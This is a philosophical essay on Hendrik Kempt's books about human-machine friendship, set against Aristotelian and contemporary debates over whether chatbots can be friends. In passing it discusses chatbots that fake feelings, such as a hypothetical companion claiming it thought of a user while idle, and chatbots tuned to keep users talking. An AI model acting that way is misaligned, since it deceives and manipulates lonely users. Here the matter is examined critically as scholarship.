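# Hendrik Kempt's "Synthetic Friends" and the philosophy of human-machine friendship

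## Aristotle's account of friendship and the dispute over robot friends up to 2022

Hendrik Kempt is a philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In *Synthetic Friends: A Philosophy of Human-Machine Friendship* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2022), Kempt asks whether people can be friends with machines in a philosophically meaningful sense, and argues that such friendships may contribute to a good life. Philosophers had been arguing about robot friends since the mid-2000s, and most took their idea of friendship from Aristotle.

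### Three kinds of friendship

Aristotle devoted two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, VIII and IX, to friendship. He began by saying that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. He sorted friendships into three kinds by what attaches the friends to each other. In a utility friendship, such as one between business partners, the friends value some advantage they get from each other. In a pleasure friendship, such as one between people who play tennis together, they value the enjoyment. In a virtue friendship, each friend values the other for their good character and wishes them well for their own sake.

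Friendships of utility and pleasure end easily because the friends are attached to a benefit that may stop. Aristotle thought that young people make and drop friends quickly because their pleasures change. Virtue friendship lasts longer and is much rarer. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) summarise its requirements as two people of the right character, an interest in becoming better through each other's company, and a good deal of time. Coburn, reviewing *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Friendship*, recalls that Aristotle called such a friend "another self".

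In Book VIII, Aristotle gives two reasons why no one can be friends with a lifeless thing such as wine, and his argument bears directly on machines. Wine does not return the drinker's affection, and the drinker cannot sensibly wish the wine well, except by hoping that it keeps until he drinks it. Most of the modern dispute concerns the first reason, which is about what the object can give.

Scholars disagree about how far utility and pleasure friendships fall short of the best kind. On a common reading, these friends care about each other only as a means. John Cooper rejected that reading in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship*, he held that even these friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that usefulness or pleasure is merely the cause of their goodwill. This matters for robots because many writers readily accept that people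 can have utility and pleasure friendships with machines, but if Cooper is right, those friendships require goodwill too.

Modern authors have turned Aristotle's description into lists of conditions. Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021) has the longest, with nine conditions collected from the literature, including empathy, honesty, special duties towards friends, and help in coming to know oneself. John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, uses four. He set them out in a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), together with a critic's reasons for thinking that robots fail each one.

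| Condition | What it requires | Why a critic thinks robots fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutuality | Goodwill or care runs both ways, and both friends recognise it | A robot has no inner life, so it has no interests, values or concerns to share |
| Authenticity | What a friend appears to feel or intend matches what they do feel or intend | Manufacturers add gestures and tones of voice that suggest care where there is none |
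| Equality | The friends stand on an equal footing | A robot is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others |
| Shared life (Danaher's "diversity") | Friends do many different things together | Most robots can interact with people only in narrow ways |

Danaher also counts shared values and interests as part of mutuality. The worry about narrow interaction has weakened the most over time. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) reject friendship with AI altogether, but grant that chatbots now converse on a wide range of subjects, tell jokes and refer back to earlier events. The objection about equality was never strong either, since many human friends are unequal. The remaining dispute is over mutuality and, with it, authenticity.

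### The objection from mutual care

The standard argument against robot friends is short:

1. Friendship requires that the friends care about each other.
2. Machines cannot care about anyone.
3. Therefore machines cannot be friends.

The premise about friendship has wide support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mutual caring as a necessary condition on "just about every view". Weijers and Munn distinguish two versions of the premise about machines. The weak version is that existing machines cannot care, while the strong version is that no machine ever will, because machines are the wrong kind of thing.

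Alexis Elder holds the weak view. According to Weijers and Munn, Elder accepts that the android Data from *Star Trek* could be a real friend, and objects only that existing robots are too simple to offer more than the experience of friendship. Elder (2016) also warned designers of companion robots for elderly patients against "manufacturing false friends" and preferred robots unlikely to fool anyone. Paro, a robot seal, is safer in this respect than a realistic robot baby, since few patients have much experience of seals.

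Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson gave the objection its most developed form in 2020. They think proper friendship needs proper reciprocity, which near-future AI cannot supply. A program that imitates reciprocity can offer at most what they call "as-if friendship", which Weijers and Munn describe as a relationship that people may enjoy or learn from but cannot accurately regard as real friendship. Fröding and Peterson go further than most critics in saying that users ought not to have friendship feelings towards a machine at all. Yet they want engineers to build as-if friends, because they fear that people who grow used to servile assistants will become worse people. They think a machine that sometimes contradicts or reprimands its user would do less damage to character.

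The view remains current. In the doctoral thesis *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) argues that existing robots fail conditions of mutual love and mutual recognition, and that some human-robot relationships are "quasi-friendships".

Critics usually add a moral objection to the conceptual one. As Coggins (2025) recounts in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that anyone who lets an elderly person believe a robot cares about them takes part in a lie. Others fear that people will come to prefer agreeable robots to difficult humans. The deception objection assumes that the robot is not really a friend, so it depends largely on the argument above. The fear about displacement does not, since a real friend can also take the place of other people.

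### Three replies

In reply, Danaher challenges the premise that machines cannot care, or at least the confidence with which people assert it. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he accepts the demanding ideal of virtue friendship and argues that robots can plausibly meet it. Tony Prescott and Julie Robillard, in *Are friends electric?*, quote his definition of virtue friendship as resting on "mutual good will and well-wishing", with mutual admiration and shared values.

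Nobody can look into a friend's mind, so people rely on the friend saying and doing things that suggest shared interests and values, and seldom doing anything that suggests an ulterior motive. Danaher calls these "consistent performances", a phrase that draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday encounters in the language of the theatre. Danaher reasons that if consistent performances are enough to establish mutuality and authenticity between humans, they are enough when a robot gives them. He argues that a robot needs to meet the remaining conditions, equality and a shared life, only imperfectly, because human friends also differ in ability and meet only in certain settings.

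In the IEET essay, Danaher had admitted that robots' performances were not yet good enough. He had also argued that if robots cannot be virtue friends, they can still be useful or pleasant ones, and may help virtue friendships between humans. For example, a person who depends on a relative for care is not on an equal footing with that relative, and a robot that takes over some of the care could restore equality between them.

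Ryland, who wants robot friendship to be possible, thinks Danaher's conditions are too easy to satisfy. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, will talk about dinosaurs for as long as Ryland likes without sounding bored, but that does not make it a friend or show that it is interested in dinosaurs. Danaher could demand a richer performance that includes some unprompted behaviour, but in 2021 that would have excluded nearly every existing robot. Better chatbots have since weakened this complaint.

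They do not address a deeper one, which is that behaviour may be all the evidence anyone has that someone is a friend without being what friendship consists in. Lott and Hasselberger imagine discovering that a warm and helpful friend had all along regarded you purely as a means to some other end. You would stop thinking of them as a friend, even though nothing they had said or done would have changed. Danaher's answer in the IEET essay is that humans betray each other too, so robots need be no worse. That addresses the risk of betrayal, but it does not explain why the discovery should matter so much if friendship required only performance. Sven Nyholm argues similarly in Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* that people care about how others think, and that imitating friendly behaviour does not supply this. With a machine, people also have evidence besides its behaviour,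 because they know something about how engineers built it.

Coggins challenges the appeal to Goffman on sociological grounds. People who hide a stigmatised identity, such as a gay man who passes as straight at work, perform all day, but they tend to stop performing in order to make a friend, telling that person something true about their lives that they keep from others. On this view, friendship requires honest disclosure of one's own history, and a robot has no history of experiences to disclose. A defender of Danaher can reply that the listener still has only the speaker's word for it. But the example shows that people value the disclosure for being true, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a convincing act would be just as good.

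Ryland drops the virtue ideal and loosens the premise about friendship. Only mutual good will is necessary, because someone who means you harm is not a friend to any degree. The other components on the list of nine are optional, and a friendship is stronger the more of them it has. For example, Bill, a colleague, offers good will and shared activities, while Sam, an old friend, also offers acknowledged friendship, empathy and special duties. Both are friends, but Sam is the closer one. On this account, a person can already have a weak friendship with a social robot, because the two can share some activities, and stronger friendships may follow as robots improve. Ryland thinks this greatly weakens the charge of deception, because nobody has to pretend that the robot loves its owner.

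Ryland's argument then depends on robots meeting the one condition Ryland keeps, good will, and the defence of this is weak. Ryland answers the objection that robots show no good will in a footnote, which says that dystopian fiction has coloured people's view of robots and that manufacturers program social robots not to harm humans. But a toaster with a safety cut-out also avoids harming people, and nobody credits it with good will. Lott and Hasselberger make the objection more precise by arguing that the good will that matters in friendship is care for the other person for that person's sake, and that a design that prevents harm is no sign of such care. Ryland has shown convincingly that human friendship comes in degrees, but whether a robot can be a friend to any degree still depends on whether it can care, which is the question the standard objection raised.

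Dan Weijers and Nick Munn deny that friendship requires feelings of care, so for them it doesn't matter whether a machine could have such feelings. They imagine three friends, Shelly, Sam and Charlie. Shelly and Sam wish Charlie equally well, but Shelly is very emotional and Sam is not. When Charlie loses a loved one, Shelly may be too distraught to help, while Sam comes and helps. Weijers and Munn conclude that feelings matter in friendship only as a sign of caring intentions and the behaviour that follows from them. They add that requiring feelings would unfairly exclude some people from friendship. Depersonalisation disorder, for example, can leave people unable to feel love for a family they still know they value.

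In place of feeling they propose two conditions, which are jointly sufficient:

- mutual positive intentions, meaning that each party wants good things for the other and believes that bringing them about is worthwhile;
- a preponderance of rewarding interactions, meaning that for each party the rewarding encounters clearly outweigh the rest.

A con artist who spends pleasant months with a victim does not meet the condition on intentions, and two kindly colleagues who bore each other do not meet the one on rewards. Weijers and Munn then turn to Replika, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. They report that many users care about their Replikas, and that some members of a Facebook group for users say they have talked to theirs almost daily for years. On the machine's side, they argue that a program with a person's good among its goals is functionally no different from a human friend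 with the matching beliefs and desires, and that favourable ratings from the user can count as its rewards. They do not see it as a problem that programmers give the program its goals, since genes and upbringing give humans their preferences.

Weijers and Munn cite people with depersonalisation disorder and Spock, the unemotional *Star Trek* character. Both lack warm feelings but still have minds, including beliefs about who matters and why. These cases support the claim that friendship does not require warm emotion, but not the further claim that a friend need not want or believe anything. Critics of robot friendship can accept the first claim and reject the second. Even on a purely functional reading, it matters which goal the program serves. If a company tunes a chatbot to win high ratings or keep users talking, it may benefit users only as a by-product, and the relationship starts to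 resemble the con artist's. Weijers and Munn assert that Replika is programmed to benefit users, but their evidence is mostly users' own reports.

Another problem, which goes back to Aristotle's remark about wine, is whether a human can care about a machine for its own sake. Weijers and Munn say that a person who has restored an old car can want the next owner to look after it for the car's own sake. Lott and Hasselberger disagree, arguing that a camel has a good of its own, which its eating and breathing serve, whereas what counts as good for a car depends on what people want from cars. An enthusiast may love a car for its lines or its history, but that is still the enthusiast's interest. They say the same of chatbots, and conclude that a person who understands what a chatbot is cannot sensibly be a friend to it, whatever it might do in return. They admit that they have no full account of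 what it takes to have a good of one's own, and they are unsure about societies and works of art. Weijers and Munn also point out that some people value plants, rivers and ecosystems for their own sake. A plant is alive, so it has a good of its own by Lott and Hasselberger's test, but a river is a harder case for them.

In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) have since restated their position as a "flexible conception" of friendship. They defend it against four objections: that humans cannot see AI as a friend, that such friendships are unequal, that AI lacks the capacity to be a friend, and that it displaces more valuable human friends. They also discuss what governments and companies would owe users. Their 2022 paper had already suggested that if a chatbot can be a friend, a company that shuts the service down may in effect be killing people's friends,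 and may owe users a warning or compensation.

### The relational approach

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel asked a different question about robots, whether they have moral standing, meaning that people owe them consideration for their own sake. The usual method is to look for some inner property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and to grant standing to whatever has it. On the relational approach, a machine's standing also depends on how people relate to it. Farzulla (2025) describes Coeckelbergh's 2012 version as judging entities by how they appear and function within relationships. In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel argued that people have an ethical obligation to keep open the possibility of a robot becoming an "Other", and Ryland takes this to leave room for robot friends.

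Extending the relational approach to friendship needs its own argument. People can owe consideration to a stranger or a wild animal without being friends with either, and mutuality requires something of both parties, however one of them regards the other. The extension is still tempting because friendship is itself a relationship, and a theorist who starts there need not first settle what goes on inside the machine. Kempt's own account, first set out in a 2020 book on chatbots, is relational.

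## Kempt's 2020 book on chatbots and social relationships

In *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI*, Kempt asks whether people can have meaningful social relationships with chatbots, and how these would affect relationships between people. Palgrave Macmillan published the book in September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of Kempt's examples is Duplex, a Google telephone assistant from 2018 that added thinking noises and interjections to its speech to sound human. Companion chatbots were already popular when the book came out. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) cites an estimate of seven million Replika users in 2020, and a 35% rise in its traffic during the COVID-19 lockdown.

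Kempt writes about "artificial speakers", programs that can analyse human language and reply in it. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a robot's body as the intelligent thing, since the same program could run on other hardware. People make a similar mistake when they call a fridge smart for reordering the milk, which is done by software connected to the cloud. Kempt regards most AI as a convincing simulation of behaviour. He expected chatbots to get better at conversation but did not expect general AI to arrive soon. His case for relationships with machines therefore has to work even if chatbots feel nothing.

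### The missing category

Kempt's argument starts from how engineers improve chatbots. They make the programs imitate human speech more closely, which makes it harder for listeners to tell whether a person or a program is speaking. Google designed Duplex to hesitate on the telephone, for example, although a hesitation is normally a sign that someone is thinking. Kempt argues that chatbots bring epistemic uncertainty into human conversation, meaning that people can no longer be sure of things they used to take for granted about whoever is talking to them.

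His remedy is to give chatbots a new classification or status. People know what to expect of strangers, shop assistants and dogs, and whether it makes sense to thank them, because each has a familiar place in social life. A law requiring disclosure that a voice belongs to a machine would be simpler, but the person on the line might still wonder what to expect of the machine and whether it makes sense to thank it.

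Kempt thinks chatbots lack a social place because the existing social categories are too coarse. A talking machine has to be classed as either a person or an appliance, and it fits neither category well. He partly blames this shortage of categories for the push to build ever more humanlike machines, which then frighten people. The shortage also makes it harder to imagine relationships with machines that would be good for everyone involved.

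### From social descriptors to relationships

Kempt needs an account of what social categories are to show that a society can add one. He bases it on social descriptors, words such as "friend" or "colleague" that place someone in a social relationship. In his chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he describes society as a network of relationships and defines a social relationship as one that is embedded and consequential. The abstracts belong to the revised 2025 edition, but they follow the plan he gave in the 2020 introduction.

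Kempt rejects essentialism, the view that a social category has a fixed nature that everything in it must share. On his view, people assign descriptors such as "colleague" for practical reasons, and assigning them helps to bring the relationships into being. Examining a woman would not reveal that she is someone's colleague, because that depends on her place in an organisation. Once she has that place, she and her colleagues can ask things of each other that they could not ask of strangers. If he is right, nobody has to find the essence of a social partner inside a chatbot before giving it a place in social life.

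A chatbot is neither human nor physically present, so Kempt offers a precedent for each difference. Pets show that people can bring a non-human into social life by giving it a category of its own. Friendships and other relationships conducted entirely online show that a relationship can be meaningful without people being physically near each other.

However, both involve a mind on the other side. A dog is glad when its owner comes home, and an online friend is a person who reads the messages, so combining the two does not produce a case without a mind. Kempt's example of children who treat plastic pets with the care and empathy they would show a living animal comes closer. Wrye (2009), in *Beyond Pets*, similarly uses virtual pets to argue that being a pet arises from social relations and how people treat the thing, and requires no essential qualities. This supports Kempt's account of categories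 but helps him less with friendship, because almost every account of friendship requires mutuality, while a pet need not return its owner's good will.

### A second domestication

Kempt compares his proposal to the domestication of animals. Humans took some animals into their households and gave them the status of pets, distinct from that of people or tools. Chatbots could likewise receive a status of their own in what Kempt calls a second domestication, a change in the categories that a whole society shares. Media scholars also use the word "domestication" for how people fit a new technology into their daily lives, and *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* applies that sense to Replika users.

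The comparison gives Kempt a model of attachment without confusion, which he wants for chatbots too. A man who loves his dog need not believe that it is a child, and he knows roughly what he owes it and what it will never do for him. In the PhilPeople abstracts, Kempt rejects anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as human, because he thinks its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. He also denies that people relate to machines through mental states or a gendered appearance. He rejects the idea that chatbots are instances of "objective spirit", Hegel's term for the shared mind that exists in a society's customs and institutions, and concludes that they open up a social category of their own.

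The comparison with pets is too generous to chatbots in one respect. A dog can be hungry, frightened or in pain, so its owner can treat it well or badly, and the rules about keeping pets exist partly for the animal's sake. If chatbots feel nothing, the rules for the new category can protect only people.

Kempt's account of descriptors also raises a worry he calls "relational arbitrariness". If people create relationships by assigning words, it seems that anyone could acquire a friend or a spouse by saying so. His bibliography includes a 2008 newspaper report about a woman who married the Eiffel Tower. In the paperback (Kempt, 2021), the section after the one on domestication is titled "Against Relational Arbitrariness". Neither his introduction nor his abstracts set out the reasoning, but his definition of a social relationship suggests a reply. A marriage to the Eiffel Tower is hardly embedded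 or consequential, since no registry recognises it and it doesn't change the tower. A relationship with a pet easily qualifies, because vets treat pets, landlords forbid them and families mourn them.

Unlike the tower, a chatbot can also converse with people. Kempt stresses that no earlier technology had managed stable, interactive communication in people's own language. This is a good reason to treat chatbots differently from towers, but it is a fact about what the machine can do, and the relational approach was supposed to make such facts less important.

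The test also rules out only private whims. Suppose a village consults a statue before every harvest and plants what the priests say it recommends. The relationship is embedded in village life and has large consequences, but the villagers are still wrong to think the statue advises them.

### Relating to a machine by mistake

Chatbot users may be in the villagers' position. Someone may confide in a chatbot every evening because they believe, or half believe, that it cares. The relationship does not prove that belief true, and the person might end the relationship if they found out the belief was false.

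This objection has become more pressing as chatbots have improved. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that current chatbots mimic human speech but lack the moral and rational capacities needed for genuine respect between persons. People readily anthropomorphise them, and designers appear to encourage it. Users therefore often treat a chatbot as they would a moral agent, which the three philosophers consider incompatible with the users' own dignity.

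Kempt answers by rejecting anthropomorphism. He agrees that imitation of humans is a problem, and he wants a separate category so that people no longer have to choose between treating a chatbot as a human and refusing to relate to it at all. On this view, the new category would correct the mistake of treating chatbots as humans instead of relying on it.

Research on users gives him some support. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Users liked humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance, but also constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which no human friend offers. They formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. They do not seem to have mistaken a program for a person, and a category between person and appliance would describe their experience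 better than either of those two.

But a correct belief may not be enough. Monti et al. (2026), writing about Replika, review decades of research in which people applied social rules to computers they knew were machines, even when they rejected anthropomorphism. Someone who knows that Replika is a program may still come to expect care from it and feel hurt when it forgets a birthday. The objection from dignity also concerns how people behave towards chatbots, so knowing what a chatbot is does not fully answer it. For Kempt's proposal to work, the new category would have to change people's habits as well as their vocabulary. Relationships with pets suggest that this is possible, since people talk to their dogs without resenting them for failing to give advice.

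### Rights, design and blame

Kempt then considers what his approach would mean for the debate over robot rights, and finds that a relational approach close to Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's "defuses" many of the issues behind it. Disputes about whether robots deserve rights tend to stall on whether a robot is conscious. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) think deciding moral status by relationships is especially useful when people are unsure what properties an entity has, and they ask why, exactly, a particular AI lacks sentience.

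The approach lets people decide how to treat a machine before anyone solves the problem of consciousness. It works less well for a being that nobody relates to. A stray dog that no one has noticed can still suffer, and most people would say its suffering matters. The same would presumably be true of a machine running unnoticed in a data centre, if it could suffer.

Kempt accepts that human-centred design, which builds systems around the needs of the people who use them, requires some limits on the relational approach. He does not specify the limits in his abstract, but his introduction suggests a reason for them. Artificial speakers are designed, and Kempt thinks people should ideally agree on their form democratically. At present, a company chooses how affectionate its chatbot is and can later change this.

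*Chatbots as social companions* describes a later case in which Replika users who had romantic relationships with their chatbots suffered a sudden disruption after a sanction meant to protect children. Considered alone, those relationships would be a strong reason against the change. But a design centred on human needs also has to consider the children, and whether the company should have encouraged such attachments in the first place.

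Kempt proposes understanding conversational AI as "digital persons" to explain responsibility and blame. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who makes a promise takes on a commitment, and the hearer gains a claim on that speaker. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots leave a gap here, because they produce promises and statements for which no one is clearly responsible. It also argues that treating the chatbot as someone else's proxy does not close the gap. If a chatbot were a digital person, the hearer could at least blame the chatbot itself.

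The word "person" need not imply a mind, since the law already treats companies as persons. But a company has money to pay damages and directors who can change its policy, and a chatbot has neither. When users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages in 2016, people could blame Tay, but only Microsoft could apologise or take it offline. Calling a chatbot a person might make it easier for its maker to avoid blame. The term also fits poorly with Kempt's rejection of anthropomorphism, because blame is normally meant for someone who can understand it and answer for what they did. Van der Rijt and colleagues object to treating machines this way.

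Kempt also expected human-machine relationships to divide people into what he called robophobes and robophiles. He compares people who dismiss artificial speakers as possible partners to people who dismiss the idea of relating to toy pets. The tension he predicted has appeared. Research cited in *Chatbots as social companions* found that many members of an online forum for Replika users feel misunderstood by the general population. The division is less clear than his terms suggest, though, because the heavy users in *She's Like a Person but Better* themselves struggled to reconcile their relationships with social norms. Calling critics robophobes also prejudges the dispute, because a phobia is an irrational fear, and critics such as Lott and Hasselberger give an argument for rejecting friendship with machines.

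### Friendship left open

Kempt's test applies to social relationships in general, and friendship is a demanding one. A debtor and a creditor who loathe each other have a relationship that is embedded in social life and has serious consequences for both. A chatbot could therefore pass the test without coming any closer to being a friend.

Kempt's account also offers support both for and against calling chatbots friends. If people assign the word "friend" for practical reasons, they might extend it to chatbots, as they have to people they know only online. But if chatbots belong in a category of their own, as pets do, "friend" may be as misleading for a chatbot as "child" is for a dog. To call a chatbot a friend in more than name, Kempt would also have to address mutual good will. He denies that people relate to machines through mental states, but good will is usually thought to be a mental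 state. He would need either an account of good will that a machine could satisfy or a kind of friendship that doesn't require it.

Aristotle's other point about wine, that nobody can sensibly wish it well, raises a further difficulty for friendship with programs. Kempt notes that an AI, unlike an animal, can be duplicated, altered and moved to different hardware. A person who wishes a chatbot well would have to know whether the friend is the program that millions of people use, the character on one screen, or the record of their own conversations.

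## The argument of "Synthetic Friends"

Kempt (2022) asks in *Synthetic Friends* whether a relationship with a machine can be a friendship, a question his earlier book on chatbots left open. *Synthetic Friends* came out in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After chapters headed "Why even?" and "Critical Perspectives", Kempt covers the social philosophy of technology and theories of friendship. He then discusses "digital hermits", synthetic friends and their social integration, and finally criticism. Palgrave's summary of the book outlines the main argument, but doesn't include Kempt's replies to his critics or explain what he means by a digital hermit.

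The main line has five steps:

1. Whether people can be friends with machines depends on what friendship is.
2. Philosophers formed their concept of friendship thousands of years ago.
3. Social technology has since made new forms of friendship possible between people across the globe.
4. Philosophers should therefore re-examine the concept.
5. An account of friendship with machines should reflect what is unique about that relationship.

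Kempt also claims that these friendships may contribute to a good life. That claim needs a separate argument, because a friendship can be bad for someone.

### Revising Aristotle

Danaher had kept Aristotle's ideal of virtue friendship, whereas Kempt wants to revise the ancient concept of friendship. Palgrave's summary does not mention Aristotle by name, but the ancient concept in this debate is Aristotle's.

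One way to revise the concept of friendship would be to relax its conditions, as Ryland did, so that a chatbot counts as a weak friend on the same scale as human friends. Kempt's emphasis on a unique relationship suggests instead a separate kind of friendship with its own standards. On that view, a chatbot need not be a worse friend because it cannot visit someone in hospital, just as we don't judge a penfriend by the standards we apply to a neighbour.

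Aristotle offers some precedent, since he recognised more than one kind of friendship, but he counted utility and pleasure friendships as friendships because they resemble the best kind. Lott and Hasselberger similarly think that people understand "Facebook friends", or the paid "friendship" of an escort, by comparison with a central case in which two people care about each other for their own sakes, know that they do, and share some of their lives. If they are right, Kempt cannot create a new kind of friendship just by describing a new relationship. He also has to say what it shares with the central case.

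### From distant friends to machines

Kempt re-examines the concept of friendship because technology has already changed it. Aristotle thought that friends need to spend their days together. He allowed that distance interrupts the activity of a friendship without ending it, but added that a long absence seems to make people forget their friends. Two people who play chess and talk online every night but have never met in person are a good counterexample, because they still share a large part of their lives.

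But as with the online friendships in the 2020 book, both parties are people, so the example does not show that friendship can exist without mutuality. In *Evolving friendship?*, Bosch, Fernandez-Borsot and colleagues (2022) make the related complaint that research on virtue friendship, both online and with artificial companions, has neglected "the change in the subject with whom one becomes a friend". A companion chatbot is itself the potential friend, rather than a new way to reach one, as the internet was.

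Online friendship may even count against Kempt. Suppose one of the chess players learns that the other was always a program that a company ran to keep customers on its site. He would probably feel that he had lost a friend, or had never had one. The distance had not bothered him, so he must be upset because nobody was at the other end.

A more modest version of the inference works. If people have dropped one condition that once seemed essential, a philosopher cannot rule out machine friends just because they fail an ancient definition, but must explain why the condition they fail matters. There was no good explanation for requiring physical presence, but there is one for requiring mutuality, since being cared about is much of what people want from a friend.

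The 2020 book's comparison with pets is closer in one way, because a pet is a new kind of partner and not just a new way of reaching an old one. Lott and Hasselberger report that Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, uses the same comparison to predict that robots will form a new category of valuable relationship. Even if she is right, "friendship" may not be the right name for it.

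### What makes a friend synthetic

Kempt uses "synthetic friend" for a machine with which a person has a distinctive kind of friendship. According to Palgrave's summary, the book outlines the features of such friends, but the summary doesn't list them. The word "synthetic" can describe a real thing that is made artificially, like a synthetic diamond, or an imitation, like synthetic leather. Danaher thinks a robot could be a synthetic friend in the first sense, while Fröding and Peterson's "as-if friend" is one in the second.

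Kempt's synthetic friend seems closer to nylon, which manufacturers first sold as a substitute for silk but people now value for its own properties. Nylon is a fabric but not silk. The dispute is then about whether "friend" works like "silk", a word for one particular thing, or like "fabric", a word for anything that does a certain job. Lott and Hasselberger's central case makes it more like "silk", while Kempt's view that people assign social descriptors for practical reasons makes it more like "fabric".

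The bioethicist Nancy Jecker has described one version of such a friendship. As Lott and Hasselberger explain, Jecker accepts that robots do not like people back. She drops mutuality and defines "e-friendship" as affection that runs only from the person to the robot. The person likes a particular robot, wants to be with it and does not want it to come to harm. But a fan can feel all of this about a singer who has never heard of them. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, argues that an account of friendship is wrong if it includes an obsessive fan and their idol.

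A defender of synthetic friends can answer that the singer doesn't reply, while a companion chatbot responds to what a user just said and can remember what they said last week. Kempt had already stressed in 2020 that interactive conversation sets chatbots apart from earlier technology, so responsiveness is a natural candidate for one of the features. It distinguishes a chatbot from an idol, but not from a good receptionist, who also answers promptly and remembers names.

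Prvulovich also considers and rejects the idea that AI friends belong to a different category from human friends, as an audiobook differs from a printed book. Prvulovich thinks the two kinds have no common measure by which to compare them, because the intimacy between human friends depends on what each of them thinks and feels. This is a good objection to anyone who says that AI friends are as good as human ones, or better. Kempt's claim that the relationship is unique does not require that comparison. But the objection is still a problem for him, because an audiobook and a printed book are both books because they contain the same text, and he needs a similar shared feature that makes both relationships friendships.

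"Synthetic" also implies a maker, which matters if machines ever come to care about people. VandenHombergh (2026), in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, argues that befriending a machine would be wrong even then. A machine that really cared about its user would want to be friends, but its designers would have caused that desire without persuading it of anything, and would have made sure that its ability to want things worked only in the user's favour. VandenHombergh compares this to a version of *Romeo and Juliet* in which the Capulets raise Juliet from infancy to love only Romeo. Romeo learns of the plan and proposes anyway, taking unfair advantage of what her family did to her.

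Parents and teachers also shape what children want, but VandenHombergh replies that they ideally do so for the child's good, whereas companies would shape the machine's wants for the user's good. A machine's makers could also have its interests at heart, but this is unlikely when the machine is a product sold to relieve loneliness. The argument therefore creates a difficulty for Danaher's approach, on which the best robot friend would meet the condition of mutuality. A synthetic friend that has no wants avoids the charge of exploitation but fails that condition.

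### An evening conversation

Suppose Ruth, a widow in her seventies, talks every evening to a companion chatbot called Leo. It remembers her sister's name, asks how her hospital appointment went and tells her it has been thinking of her. Some real users describe similar relationships. Lott and Hasselberger quote John Tattersal, who had lost most of his family and said he loved his Replika "like she was human".

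Leo does badly on the Aristotelian conditions. Its kind replies are weak evidence of good will, because a companion chatbot can produce them by classifying the mood of Ruth's messages and generating text to match. Ruth also has few occasions to feel good will toward Leo. Friends share in each other's fortunes, and Ruth is delighted when her sister's knee heals, but nothing comparable happens to Leo unless its maker invents a life for it. Leo's remark that it has been thinking of her fails the condition of authenticity if the program was idle all day. They are hardly equals, since Ruth can delete Leo and the company can change it overnight. They share part of a life by talking daily, but Leo cannot sit beside her in the waiting room.

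So Leo is not a virtue friend. On the common reading of Aristotle, it could still be a pleasure or utility friend, because Ruth enjoys the conversations and they help her. If Cooper was right that those friendships also require good will, Leo is not a pleasure or utility friend either.

Kempt's relational approach starts from the part Leo plays in Ruth's life. His abstracts on PhilPeople show that he defended this approach in 2020 and again in the revised edition of 2025, so it is reasonable to read the book on friendship the same way. The relationship is consequential because Ruth plans her evenings around it and sleeps better afterwards. It is embedded if her daughter knows about Leo and asks after it. Ruth would then learn from the term "synthetic friend" that Leo will be patient at three in the morning, that it will not need her help, and that a company may store what she tells it.

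This describes Ruth's situation better than simply saying that she has no friend, but it works only if she accepts the description, and people's beliefs about their chatbots are often unsettled. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, an empirical study of people's feelings towards AI companions, explains this ambivalence using the philosopher Paula Sweeney's theory that people can treat a chatbot both as a piece of technology and as a fictional character. Fintan Mallory similarly describes the attitude to the character as make-believe. One participant in the study, Tim, spoke of his companion with an ironic distance that suggested he did not mean everything literally.

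If Ruth is playing along in this way, Leo's remark about thinking of her does not deceive her, any more than a novel deceives its readers. But weeping for Anna Karenina does not make a reader her friend. If Ruth believes that Leo cares, she is probably mistaken, and if she only pretends that it does, the friendship seems to be part of the pretence. Kempt therefore has to show that Ruth can have a real relationship with something she knows to be a machine.

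Part of what happens between them fits that description. Whatever she imagines about Leo's feelings, it does answer what she said and remind her of the appointment, and a person could value that without any illusion. To show that this is friendship rather than a very good service, Kempt has to say what a synthetic friend offers beyond responsiveness.

### Machine friends and the good life

Kempt claims only that friendships with machines can potentially contribute to a good life. This could be true even if many of them do harm. VandenHombergh cites studies suggesting that artificial companions may improve well-being, and users' own accounts also suggest this. Lott and Hasselberger quote a Replika user who has friends and family and says that his companion "fills in some too quiet corners" of life in the city.

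Such benefits don't show that the relationships are friendships, since a piano or a dog can also fill a quiet evening. For Aristotle, friends are part of a good life and not only a means to feeling better, so someone who took a pill for loneliness would still lack part of a good life. Kempt could be claiming that synthetic friends are useful in the way the pill is, or that having one is itself part of living well. The first claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't need the word "friend". The second would be a real disagreement with his critics, and it requires an explanation of what is valuable about the relationship apart from its effects.

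Lott and Hasselberger doubt even the useful version. They think it is a mistake to look for a tool to fix loneliness, and that "friend-tools" may weaken people's ability to form friendships. Ruth has probably gained something if Leo replaced evenings alone with the television. But if Leo replaced calls to her sister, Ruth may have lost more than she gained, even if she finds Leo easier to talk to. Kempt's "potentially" allows for both outcomes.

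### What changed from the first book

In both books, Kempt starts from a concept that machines do not fit, shows that people have extended it before, and proposes a separate category for machines.

| | 2020 book | 2022 book |
|---|---|---|
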